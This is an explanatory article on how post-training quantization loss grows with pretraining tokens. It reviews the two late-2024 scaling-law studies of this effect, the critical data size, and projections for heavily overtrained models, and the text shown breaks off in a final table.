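# Quantization limits and the scaling of language models through pretraining compute

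## What is quantization, and why does it matter for how models are trained?

Quantization means storing or computing the numbers inside a neural network in fewer bits, by rounding each number to the nearest value on a coarser scale. Developers of large language models use it mainly to cut the cost of running a finished model. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 shrinks the model to a quarter of its size and can make it generate text nearly four times as fast. It also makes the model less accurate, because the rounded numbers differ slightly from the trained ones. If this loss of accuracy grows the longer a model trains, quantization matters for training too, because developers consider the cost of running a model when they choose its size and how long to train it.

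### Parameters, tokens and loss

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most parameters are weights, which multiply the values (activations) that flow through the network as it processes text. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text. After each batch of predictions, an optimization program adjusts the parameters to make the correct tokens more probable.

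Researchers score the predictions by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a text. Lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of about 1.95. Loss is a fairly good proxy for usefulness. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, trained 47 models of different sizes and found that loss closely tracked the models' average score on a broad set of knowledge, reasoning and reading tests.

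Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. The standard formula comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs at the company DeepMind:

L = A·N^-α + B·D^-β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, because text is never fully predictable. The N and D terms are the loss added by finite model size and finite training data. The fitted constants were roughly A = 406, B = 411, E = 1.69, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the N term is 0.08 and the D term is 0.16, for a total loss of 1.94.

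Training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), is about 6ND. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in *Agentic Large Language Models* that each parameter accounts for about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program works out the correction. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore has to trade model size against training data. Before 2022, most developers favored size: GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example above, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

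Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, D/N, was 20, which has become the usual rule of thumb. One ratio can serve both small and large compute budgets if the exponents α and β are equal. At the best split, a 1% increase in parameters must bring the same gain as a 1% increase in tokens, which means αA·N^-α = βB·D^-β. When α = β, this reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which does not depend on the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the case where both exponents are about 0.35; a ratio of 20 then requires B to be about 2.85 times A. The published constants do not satisfy this exactly, and van Duijn and colleagues advise treating 20 as a calibration against real training runs.

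### Why developers overtrain small models

The rule of 20 minimizes loss for a given amount of training compute, without including the compute used to run the model afterwards. Running a model, called inference, takes about 2N FLOPs for every token it reads or writes, so a popular model can use more compute in inference than in training. Sardana and colleagues looked for the way to reach a given loss with the least total compute, which they calculated as 6N times the training tokens plus 2N times the inference tokens. In one of their cases, a developer wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects 2 trillion inference tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for longer reaches the same quality with 17 percent less total compute.

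Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in 2024, went much further, training 8 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens, close to 2,000 per parameter. With the constants above, the formula gives it a loss of 1.95, almost the same as Chinchilla's. By the 6ND rule, its training takes about a fifth more compute, but generating each token takes roughly a ninth as much. This calculation makes the small model look somewhat better than it is, since constants differ between datasets and Sardana and colleagues found that formulas fitted at ordinary ratios overestimate the benefit of extra tokens at extreme ones. They saw no plateau, though, and their smallest model was still improving at 10,000 tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) gives the same reason for training Meta's smaller models far past the compute-optimal point, which is that they do better for the same inference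 compute.

Researchers call such models overtrained, a term that describes the ratio and doesn't imply a mistake. Overtraining is now the norm. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) collected parameter and token counts for 257 published base models in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*. Dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, had a median of about 6,800 tokens per parameter below 1 billion parameters, 1,040 between 1 and 10 billion, and 210 between 10 and 100 billion. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, had a median of 1,640 tokens per active parameter. Overtraining may also be worthwhile when a developer plans to draw many answers from the model for each question, as *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) reports.

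### How rounding works

Quantization also reduces inference costs, by storing each parameter in fewer bits so that it takes less memory and less time to move. The simplest method rounds each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Signed 4-bit integers run from -8 to 7, so the software divides the largest absolute weight in a group by 7 to get the step size. It then divides every weight in the group by the step size and rounds to a whole number. Multiplying that number by the step size recovers an approximation of the original weight. With 3 bits, the integers run only from -4 to 3, so the divisor is 3 and the steps are more than twice as wide.

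For four weights whose largest value is 0.90, the step is 0.129 at 4 bits and 0.30 at 3 bits:

| Original weight | 4-bit integer | Value recovered | 3-bit integer | Value recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| -0.47 | -4 | -0.51 | -2 | -0.6 |
| 0.31 | 2 | 0.26 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.9 |

Memory holds only the small integers and one shared step size, called the scale. An individual weight may happen to have a small rounding error, as 0.31 does at 3 bits, but the worst possible error is half a step, and the step roughly doubles with each bit removed. The resulting increase in the whole model's loss is called its quantization loss.

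When weights share a scale, an outlier (a value much larger than its neighbors) makes the rounding coarser for all of them. Suppose the group also contained a weight of 9.0. The 4-bit step would become 1.29, the first three weights would all round to zero, and 0.90 would become 1.29. The usual remedy is to let fewer values share a scale. Software can keep one scale for a whole matrix, one for each row or column (a channel), or one for each small block, but smaller groups require storing more scales. In *The case for 4-bit precision*, Dettmers and Zettlemoyer (2023) ran more than 35,000 experiments on models from 19 million to 176 billion parameters and found that only small blocks and the choice of number format improved the trade-off between size and accuracy.

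The main choice of format is between integers and floating-point numbers. Integers are evenly spaced. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its magnitude and a mantissa that places it within that magnitude, so the possible values are closer together near zero. That suits weights, most of which are small. A common 4-bit floating-point type can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. With a scale of 0.15, the four weights above become 0.15, -0.45, 0.30 and 0.90. Two of these are closer to the original weights than the 4-bit integer versions were, but the smallest is further off. The formats that matter most for later sections are INT4 (4-bit integers), FP8 (8-bit floating point), and MXFP4 and NVFP4, which both combine 4-bit floating point with block scales. MXFP4 has one 8-bit scale for every 32 values and NVFP4 has one for every 16, so they use about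 4.25 and 4.5 bits per value.

### What fewer bits save

A 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at 4. The smaller version fits on fewer chips and generates text faster. To generate one token, the hardware has to move the weights from memory to the circuits that do the multiplying, and for a single user this transfer takes longer than the multiplication. If the memory delivers 3.5 terabytes a second, reading 140 gigabytes takes 40 milliseconds and reading 35 takes 10, which limits the speed to 25 and 100 tokens a second, respectively. A server that handles many users at once uses each reading of the weights for all of them, so the bottleneck shifts towards the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. IBM Research's *How low-precision computing boosts efficiency* reports that this cache can grow to eight times the size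 of the model in production systems, and it can be rounded too.

During training, chips process so many tokens at once that they spend most of their time on matrix multiplication and comparatively little waiting for weights. Rounding only the weights does not speed up that multiplication. *Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) points out that current GPUs need both inputs of a matrix multiplication in the same precision, so 4-bit weights must be converted back to 16 bits before they are multiplied by 16-bit activations. Only low-precision arithmetic saves training compute, and only on chips with circuits for it, because an 8-bit multiplication on a 16-bit multiplier still occupies the full multiplier.

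The gain is large where the hardware has circuits for low-precision arithmetic. The work of multiplying two numbers grows with the square of their length, so IBM Research estimates that each halving of the bits cuts a multiplier's silicon area and energy use to a quarter. Kumar and colleagues use a more cautious model in which training compute is proportional to the number of bits, P, so 6ND becomes (6/16)·NDP, with 16-bit training as the baseline. They add that real savings are smaller still because of overheads elsewhere in the system. IBM Research puts the speed-up from training in FP8 at up to 50 percent.

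These differences in cost separate three practices that the single word "quantization" tends to blur:

| Practice | Values in few bits | When | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training quantization (PTQ) | Usually the weights only | After training | Memory and time at inference |
| Quantization-aware training (QAT) | Weights, whenever the model makes a prediction | During training | The same, usually with less loss of accuracy; none in training |
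| Low-precision training | Weights, activations and attention values | During training | Training compute, given suitable chips |

In QAT, the training program keeps a precise copy of the weights, rounds it for each prediction, and applies the correction to the precise copy. The model therefore adapts to the rounding that will be used once it is deployed. PTQ is far easier because it requires only the finished model. Kumar and colleagues say that developers normally try PTQ first and turn to QAT if the result is too poor.

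Good post-training quantization (PTQ) methods do better than rounding each weight to the nearest available value. GPTQ (Frantar et al., 2022) runs sample text through the model to estimate how errors in different weights combine in each layer's output. It then rounds the weights a few at a time, adjusting those still unrounded to cancel the error made so far. It took about four GPU hours to quantize a 175-billion-parameter model to 3 or 4 bits per weight with negligible loss of accuracy. AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization; Lin et al., 2023) protects the few channels of weights that matter much more than the rest because they multiply large activations. It scales those weights up before rounding and scales the activations down to match, which reduces the effect of rounding error on the important weights without changing the product being computed.

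With such methods, 4 bits came to look like a safe default. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer found that, for a fixed total number of bits, 4-bit precision was almost always the best choice. For example, a 60-billion-parameter model at 4 bits generally performed better than a 30-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, which takes the same memory. But the largest models in these tests were from the GPT-3 generation and were trained on very few tokens per parameter.

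### The argument about pretraining

In late 2024, two studies, including one by Kumar and colleagues, found that models lose more from quantization the longer they train. Some researchers, including Dettmers, drew a conclusion from this about the future of pretraining as a whole. Their reasoning has four steps, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. **Longer training makes quantization costlier.** At the same size and the same number of bits, a model with more training tokens loses more. This fails if the real cause is something else about long training runs, such as the way developers shrink the size of the training steps towards the end. Even if it holds for any given model, the models people actually use may lose less than they used to, because rounding methods improve as well.

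2. **Cheap serving therefore limits useful training.** Developers overtrain and quantize for the same purpose, and if overtraining spoils quantization, the two savings partly cancel. Past some critical data size, more training would make the quantized model worse. The limit disappears in practice if it lies beyond any realistic dataset, or if QAT removes most of the loss.

3. **Lower precision has supplied much of the growth in compute.** AI chips have gone from 32-bit to 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, and now to 4-bit, and at each stage the same silicon could do more operations per second. Only a few halvings remain. How much this matters depends on the share of past growth that came from precision, as against more chips, better chips and larger budgets.

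4. **Returns to pretraining should fall.** If extra tokens stop helping the models that people can afford to run, and extra compute becomes dearer, each further dollar of pretraining buys less. That does not follow if developers can put the compute into larger models with fewer tokens per parameter, or if other sources of compute grow fast enough to replace the gains from precision.

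## Does longer training make a model harder to quantize?

Two studies from late 2024 found that longer training makes a model harder to quantize. Kumar and colleagues trained small models from scratch on different amounts of text. *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2025; preprint November 2024) used saved copies of larger models that others had trained. Both studies compared models of the same size, rounded to the same number of bits, after different amounts of training.

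A quantized model can improve with more training even as its quantization loss rises. Suppose extra training lowers the loss of a 16-bit model by 0.10 and raises its quantization loss by 0.03. The quantized model's loss still falls by 0.07, so it benefits from the extra tokens, but less than the 16-bit model does. The quantized model gets worse only when training continues past the critical data size.

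### Separate training runs of small models

Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30, 60, 110 and 220 million parameters on 1.5, 3, 6, 13 and 26 billion tokens. These counts exclude the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers. The models were tiny by current standards because the group wanted very high ratios of tokens to parameters, which were practical only with small models. The ratios ran from about 7 to nearly 900.

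The researchers trained each model in a 16-bit format to the end of its own planned run. They then used GPTQ to round the weights to between 3 and 6 bits and measured the quantization loss, written δ_PTQ. The four model sizes and five amounts of text allow at most twenty combinations, each rounded to several precisions. Most of the paper's 465 training runs tested training in fewer bits and were not part of this experiment.

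The measurements fitted this formula:

δ_PTQ = C_T · (D^γD / N^γN) · e^(-P/γpost)

The fitted exponents were γD = 0.507 and γN = 0.344, and γpost was 0.591. C_T is a constant that scales the whole expression. The other factors work as follows:

- **Training tokens (D).** Doubling the tokens multiplies the quantization loss by 2^0.507, or 1.42. Ten times the tokens multiplies it by 3.2.
- **Parameters (N).** Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by 21 percent. That is a weaker effect than the effect of tokens, so a developer who doubles the tokens needs a model 2.8 times larger to keep the quantization loss where it was.
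- **Bits (P).** Each bit removed multiplies the loss by e^(1/0.591), or 5.4. One extra bit therefore makes up for 28 times as many training tokens.

The formula is safer to use for ratios like these than for absolute losses, because the researchers fitted it with an offset in the exponent that they left out of the printed equation for readability.

The fit has an R² of 0.97, which means it accounts for 97 percent of the variation among the measured points. Kumar and colleagues calculated this on the same points they used to fit the formula. The high R² is good evidence that the formula has the right shape for these models, but much weaker evidence about models outside the measured range.

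The 30-million-parameter model was trained at ratios of tokens to parameters high enough for extra training to do harm. At low precision, its loss after rounding rose as the number of training tokens increased. At lower ratios, the rounded models kept improving with more text, though more slowly than the unrounded ones.

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether GPTQ itself caused the rise. They repeated the experiment with AWQ and with plain rounding, and the same formula fit the results with somewhat different constants. GPTQ and AWQ limit the damage in different ways, and plain rounding doesn't limit it at all, so the rise is unlikely to be a flaw in one algorithm. They concluded that any new PTQ method should be expected to behave the same way until someone shows otherwise.

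Weight decay and the learning rate schedule could also have caused the rise in quantization loss. Earlier work had traced some quantization problems to too little weight decay, a rule that pulls weights towards zero during training, so the group used a fairly strong setting throughout. They also retrained the smallest model with a learning rate that fell linearly instead of along a cosine curve. The loss still rose with the token/parameter ratio, but they tested this at only one model size.

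### Checkpoints of larger models

Ouyang and colleagues studied larger models by using Pythia instead of training their own. Pythia is a family of open models that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (*Pythia*, 2023) built for research on how models change during training. The developers trained all Pythia models on the same text in the same order and published 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) for each one.

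Ouyang and colleagues took six model sizes from this collection, between 160 million and 12 billion parameters, with twenty checkpoints of each. The earliest checkpoints had seen about 1 billion tokens and the latest 206 billion, when the training text began to repeat. They rounded the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the loss on 1,000 web texts. The paper reports more than 1,500 checkpoints because it counts every rounded version, but its main result comes from six training runs.

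They first fitted the effect of tokens, parameters and bits one at a time, and then all three together:

QiD = 0.017 · D^0.525 / (N^0.226 · P^5.50)

QiD (quantization-induced degradation) is the same quantity as δ_PTQ. Its fitted exponents barely changed between the separate fits and the joint one; the exponent of D, for example, went from 0.532 to 0.525. This suggests that the three factors act roughly independently, so doubling the training tokens raises QiD by about the same percentage at any model size.

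Putting the Pythia models' sizes, again without embedding parameters, into the formula gives these quantization losses at 206 billion tokens:

| Pythia model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.12 | 0.57 | 5.3 |
| 1 billion | 0.07 | 0.34 | 3.2 |
| 12 billion | 0.04 | 0.19 | 1.8 |

A rise of 0.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token about 80 percent of the probability it gave before. A rise of 5.3 leaves about half a percent of the original probability, which makes the model useless. With a tenth of the training tokens, every number in the table would be 70 percent smaller.

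The group then tested other text, quantization methods and models. For the 12-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia text gave nearly the same losses as the web texts. AWQ and the widely used quantization tool bitsandbytes produced the same trends as GPTQ. A formula of the same form also fitted a separate suite of research models called Spectra and the commercially developed Llama and Qwen models.

The researchers refitted the constants for these other families, however, so the check supports the general form of the law but does not show that Pythia's constants apply elsewhere. Llama and Qwen models also differ from one another in much more than their number of training tokens, so they provide a less controlled test than Pythia.

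### How well the two laws agree

Both laws rise with D and fall with N and P. The exponents of D in the two main fits, 0.507 and 0.525, are remarkably close for such different experiments. Some of that closeness is probably luck, because the exponents shift when Ouyang and colleagues fit only the 4-bit results or change the method:

| Fit | Exponent of D | Exponent of N | Effect of doubling D | Effect of ten times D and N |
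|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, GPTQ, 3 to 6 bits | 0.507 | 0.344 | ×1.42 | ×1.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, GPTQ, all bits | 0.525 | 0.226 | ×1.44 | ×1.99 |
| The same, 4 bits only | 0.655 | 0.384 | ×1.57 | ×1.87 |
| The same, AWQ, 4 bits | 0.595 | 0.399 | ×1.51 | ×1.57 |
| The same, bitsandbytes, 4 bits | 0.574 | 0.284 | ×1.49 | ×1.95 |

The 4-bit rows matter most in practice, and the effect of tokens is somewhat stronger there than in the pooled fit.

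In every row, the exponent of D is larger than the exponent of N, so quantization loss grows even when the model and dataset grow in proportion. If both become ten times larger while D/N stays at 20, these fits predict a quantization loss 46 to 99 percent higher. Kumar and colleagues describe their law as roughly a power law in D/N, but a law that depended only on this ratio would predict no increase. The common summary that larger models are easier to quantize is true of these results only when the number of tokens stays the same.

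The laws differ more in how they treat the number of bits. Kumar and colleagues chose an exponential, so each bit removed multiplies the added loss by the same factor. Ouyang and colleagues chose a power law, in which that factor grows as fewer bits remain. A simple estimate helps to compare them. When rounding errors are small, the added loss should grow roughly with the square of their size, and so with the square of the rounding step. On the integer grid described earlier, going from 4 bits to 3 makes the step 7/3 as wide, which multiplies the added loss by about 5.4.

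| Change in bits | Kumar and colleagues' law | Ouyang and colleagues' law | Square of the change in step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | ×5.4 | ×9.3 | ×9.0 |
| 4 to 3 | ×5.4 | ×4.9 | ×5.4 |
| 5 to 4 | ×5.4 | ×3.4 | ×4.6 |
| 8 to 4 | ×870 | ×45 | ×330 |

Between 4 and 3 bits, which both groups measured, the laws nearly match each other and the estimate. The match shouldn't be taken too literally, since GPTQ does more than round to the nearest value and 2-bit errors are not small. The two laws are far apart at 8 bits, but this makes little practical difference because even the power law puts the loss from 8-bit quantization below 0.001 for the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Ouyang and colleagues say that an exponential and some other forms may also fit their data reasonably well.

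The effect of the number of bits is roughly what we would expect from the geometry of rounding. The effect of training tokens is harder to explain, because training a model for longer doesn't change the rounding grid.

### Why might extra training do this?

A model that has trained for longer could lose more when quantized because its rounding errors are larger, or because errors of the same size do more damage. Both groups focus mainly on the second possibility. Their explanations are conjectures, though measurements support some of them.

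Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model packs more information into its weights as it trains on more text. Early in training, a weight may only need to be roughly right, so rounding 0.47 to 0.5 does little harm. Later, the optimizer has adjusted the finer digits to capture rarer patterns, and rounding erases them. A larger model can spread the same information over more weights, which would explain why quantization harms it less than a smaller model trained on the same number of tokens.

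It is plausible that quantization does more damage when each weight holds more information, but neither group measured how much information the weights held. The fitted exponents are also hard to reconcile with a strict version of this idea. Each further token teaches the model less than the one before, so if the damage depended on information per weight, increasing the number of tokens should matter less than cutting the number of parameters by the same factor. In the fits, increasing the number of tokens matters more.

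In an appendix section that they label speculative, Kumar and colleagues offer a more mathematical explanation based on curvature. Near the end of training, a small change in any direction barely alters the loss at first, so the effect of rounding comes mostly from how sharply the loss curves upwards. If ε is the list of rounding errors and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, then

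δ ≈ ½ · εᵀHε

For random, independent errors with variance σ², the increase in loss averages about ½σ² times the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries. The same rounding errors therefore raise the loss more in a sharply curved region than in a flat one. Researchers have found in other networks that the largest curvature rises during training and then levels off. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that language models approach that plateau so slowly that their sensitivity to rounding errors keeps growing over any realistic amount of training text.

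Other work supports the link between curvature and quantization. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for post-training quantized large language models*, studied several model families and number formats, and identified features of the loss surface around the trained weights as key factors in how well a model tolerates rounding. This finding doesn't explain what makes the surface sharper. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked curvature in a 160-million-parameter model. The curvature trace stayed steady for most of training and rose sharply when the learning rate fell.

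The same appendix also suggests that language models may learn simple features first and build complicated ones on top of them, as networks do in some simplified learning problems. Rounding would then damage the simple features and everything that relies on them, and the damage would be greater in a model with more levels of such dependence. Neither group tested this on a language model.

Ouyang and colleagues compared weights at neighboring checkpoints and found large changes early in training and very small ones later, often only in the third or fourth decimal place or beyond. They argue that while a model's weights are still changing a lot, it has to work reasonably well across a range of values, and rounding keeps the weights within that range. Late in training, the weights have settled into a much narrower range, and rounding pushes them out of it. The paper measures the shrinking changes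 but infers that they cause the quantization loss.

Researchers have also proposed using quantization loss to gauge how fully a model has been trained. On this view, a model that loses almost nothing at low precision has probably not yet made use of the precision it has, and a rise in quantization loss with longer training is a sign that the extra training was useful.

The weights alone don't fully explain how training affects quantization, because a trained network also limits the spread of rounding errors. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B and those of an untrained copy with random weights. The rounded weights were almost equally close to their original values in both networks, but by the last layer, the error in the untrained network's internal values was 5.5 times as large as in the trained network's.

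In the trained network, each block of layers tended to add error that opposed the error from earlier blocks, so the two partly canceled. When Chen and colleagues removed this cancellation in the middle layers, the final relative error nearly tripled. Training therefore makes a network more tolerant of rounding in one respect. A full explanation of the 2024 results would need to show either that this protection weakens in long training runs or that growing sensitivity outpaces it.

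### How far the results reach

Neither dataset includes a large, heavily overtrained model. Llama 3 8B has about 36 times as many parameters as Kumar and colleagues' largest model in this experiment, and it trained on nearly 580 times as many tokens as their longest run. Ouyang and colleagues included models of similar size, but at the last checkpoint their 6.9-billion-parameter model had trained on only 32 tokens per parameter and their 12-billion-parameter model on 18, compared with close to 2,000 for Llama 3 8B. Only the smallest Pythia model reached such a ratio. Applying either law to an overtrained model of several billion parameters assumes that the effects of model size and tokens per parameter combine in the same way far outside the data.

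The constants are even less likely than the form to carry over to other models. Kumar and colleagues warn that theirs are unlikely to be useful to others, because such values depend heavily on the architecture and the dataset. For instance, they estimate the loss that no amount of scaling removes at 2.76, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimate it at 1.69. Kumar and colleagues also used a single architecture and describe their trends as suggestive. In their main experiment, Ouyang and colleagues tested only dense models, not mixture-of-experts models. They add that developers now train in several stages, often finishing with selected text and then fine-tuning, which could change how quantization affects a model.

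Both groups also measured loss rather than task performance, and a small rise in average loss can come with a large drop in one skill. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for 76 quantized configurations from five model families on 11 benchmarks. Models quantized to the same number of bits ranged from keeping most of their performance to losing much of it, depending on model size, quantization method and type of task.

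Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, found that size may be a disadvantage for one skill, retrieving a name from earlier in a sentence. They compared Pythia models after equal damage to the parts that do this. In the 410-million-parameter model, the rest of the network made up for all of the damage. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about three quarters of the damage reached the output. The pattern also appeared when they damaged the parts by rounding their weights. This is consistent with the finding that larger models lose less on average, since the same number of bits may do less damage to a larger model in the first place. But it shows that average loss is a poor guide to what happens to a particular ability.

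The most serious problem with Ouyang and colleagues' law is that their checkpoints come from the middle of training runs. Biderman and colleagues planned each Pythia run to last 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value over the run. Ouyang and colleagues used no checkpoints after step 98,000, when almost a third of the run remained. Their checkpoint at 20 billion tokens comes from early in the run, when the learning rate was still near its peak. A model meant to train on only 20 billion tokens would have finished with a low learning rate and might respond to rounding quite differently.

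After the first few checkpoints, more tokens always came with a lower learning rate in these runs, so the Pythia data alone cannot separate their effects. Kumar and colleagues avoided this problem by completing a separate run for each amount of text. But Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues argue that the rise in both studies is due more to the learning rate schedule than to the amount of data.

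## When would more pretraining make a quantized model worse?

More pretraining makes a quantized model worse once the extra tokens increase quantization loss by more than they reduce the unquantized model's loss. According to the two laws from late 2024, this is mainly a risk for small models trained on a very large number of tokens and served at 4 bits or fewer. The calculations below assume that training on more tokens itself increases quantization loss, an assumption that Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues dispute.

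### The critical data size

Kumar and colleagues find the turning point by adding their formula for quantization loss to the standard formula for the loss of a language model:

L = A·N^-α + B·D^-β + E + C_T·(D^γD / N^γN)·e^(-P/γpost)

Only two terms change with the number of training tokens, D. The data term, B·D^-β, falls as D grows, and the quantization loss rises. The quantized model is at its best when one more token lowers the first by exactly as much as it raises the second:

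βB·D^(-β-1) = γD·C_T·N^-γN·e^(-P/γpost)·D^(γD-1)

Solving for D gives the critical data size:

D_crit = (βB·N^γN·e^(P/γpost) / (γD·C_T))^(1/(γD+β))

(The published derivation drops the first β from the intermediate equation, but the final formula includes it.)

This formula is a poor guide to absolute numbers of tokens. The offset that Kumar and colleagues left out of their printed equations could make D_crit about three times larger or smaller, depending on how it enters. It cancels out of ratios, though. With the fitted constants, γD + β is almost exactly 1, and the ratios are:

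- **Bits.** One more bit multiplies D_crit by 5.4. Going from 4 bits to 8 multiplies it by about 850.
- **Parameters.** Doubling the parameters raises D_crit by 27 percent, and ten times the parameters raises it 2.2 times.

A larger model can therefore be trained on more tokens in total before further pretraining makes its quantized version worse, but on fewer tokens per parameter. Increasing the number of parameters tenfold lowers the critical token/parameter ratio by a factor of 4.5.

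Even the ratios depend on β, which describes how quickly extra data stops helping. Kumar and colleagues' value of 0.50 is much higher than the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues found for larger models. With a β of 0.28, each extra bit would multiply D_crit by 8.6 instead of 5.4.

Kumar and colleagues conclude that longer training would harm a model quantized to 8 bits only if it used an unreasonable amount of data. For models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter, they find that the effect starts to matter at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

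Multiplying both sides of the balance equation by D gives a simpler test, which does not depend on C_T or the offset. At the critical data size,

δ_PTQ = (β/γD)·B·D^-β

With Kumar and colleagues' constants, β/γD is 0.98, so more data stops helping when the quantization loss is about as large as the data term. With Hoffmann and colleagues' β, it stops helping when the quantization loss is only a little over half the data term. Their formula gives Llama 3 8B a data term of 0.084, so more tokens would harm a 4-bit version if its quantization loss were already above roughly 0.04 to 0.05, depending on which group's exponent for D we use.

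### Longer training or a larger model?

Developers can spend extra training compute on training the same model on more tokens, or on increasing the model and the dataset together. Under Kumar and colleagues' law, ten times the tokens multiplies the quantization loss by 3.2 if the model size stays fixed, but by only about 1.5 if the parameters also grow tenfold. Under Ouyang and colleagues' law, the second figure is 2.

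For example, suppose a developer has trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter, and rounding it to 4 bits adds 0.02 to its loss. That is about what Ouyang and colleagues' 4-bit fit predicts. The developer now has 100 times as much compute. It would pay for training the same model on 14 trillion tokens, or a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.4 trillion. The table uses Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the 16-bit loss and each group's exponents for the growth in quantization loss:

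| Model and training tokens | Loss at 16 bits | Loss at 4 bits, Kumar and colleagues' exponents | Loss at 4 bits, Ouyang and colleagues' 4-bit exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 140 billion tokens | 2.18 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 7 billion, 14 trillion tokens | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.37 |
| 70 billion, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.94 | 1.97 | 1.97 |

At 16 bits, the two ways of using the compute give nearly the same loss, and the small model takes a tenth as much compute to run. At 4 bits, the larger model keeps nearly all of its gain, but the small model loses most or all of its own. The small model's 4-bit loss would be lowest at about 2 trillion tokens with Kumar and colleagues' exponents, or 1 trillion with Ouyang and colleagues', and training on the remaining 12 or 13 trillion tokens would raise that loss.

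These numbers combine constants from different models and datasets, so they are an illustration, not a forecast. But the contrast between the last two rows does not depend on the exact constants, because it arises from more parameters reducing quantization loss and more tokens increasing it.

An extra bit also offsets much more data growth when the model grows too. Under Kumar and colleagues' law, one more bit cancels the increase in quantization loss when parameters and tokens both grow by a factor of about 30,000. Under Ouyang and colleagues' law, going from 4 bits to 5 cancels it for a factor of about 60. At a fixed model size, the same extra bit offsets a 28-fold increase in tokens under the first law and a 10-fold increase under the second. Under both laws, quantization loss is therefore a much bigger problem for overtraining than for scaling models and datasets together.

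Quantization loss may not rise at all when model size and data grow together. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tested Pythia checkpoints trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, from models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At a fixed number of bits, quantization loss fell as the models grew. They argue that as models grow this way, the information they store grows more slowly than their parameter count, so each parameter has less to store.

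This is the opposite of what Ouyang and colleagues' law predicts for the same family of models. That prediction depends on a fairly small difference between two exponents. The group fitted these mostly to checkpoints with other token/parameter ratios, and a modest error in them could reverse the prediction. The learning rate is an unlikely explanation. The larger models' checkpoints came from later in training, when the learning rate was mostly lower. If low learning rates increase quantization loss, that should have made the larger models look worse.

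In practice, developers have scaled in both ways. *Training tokens per parameter*, a table of open models from the research group Epoch AI, shows that Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023 and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion in 2024. By Kumar and colleagues' law, the extra tokens alone would multiply the quantization loss by 2.8. One extra bit of precision would more than cancel that increase. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in such models has grown by a factor of 3.1 each year since 2022.

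Part of that growth comes from the move to mixture-of-experts models. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That is 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per total parameter, which is below Chinchilla's ratio. Kumar and colleagues' exponents predict a quantization loss 1.4 times Chinchilla's if all parameters count, and 4.4 times if only the active ones do. Both groups fitted their 2024 laws to dense models, so neither law shows which count to use.

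### The projection to 100 trillion tokens

Ouyang and colleagues used their law to predict what would happen to future models. They noted that the training data for leading models of around 7 billion parameters had grown 50 times in four years, from 300 billion tokens in 2020 to 15 trillion in 2024. They thought it very likely that models in 2025 and 2026 would train on up to 100 trillion. The first two columns of figures below are their estimates of how many tokens it takes to reach a given quantization loss at 4 bits. The last column extends those estimates to 100 trillion tokens:

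| Model size | Tokens for a loss of 0.2 | Tokens for a loss of 0.5 | Loss at 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 18 trillion | 1.5 |
| 70 billion | 17 trillion | 70 trillion | 0.6 |
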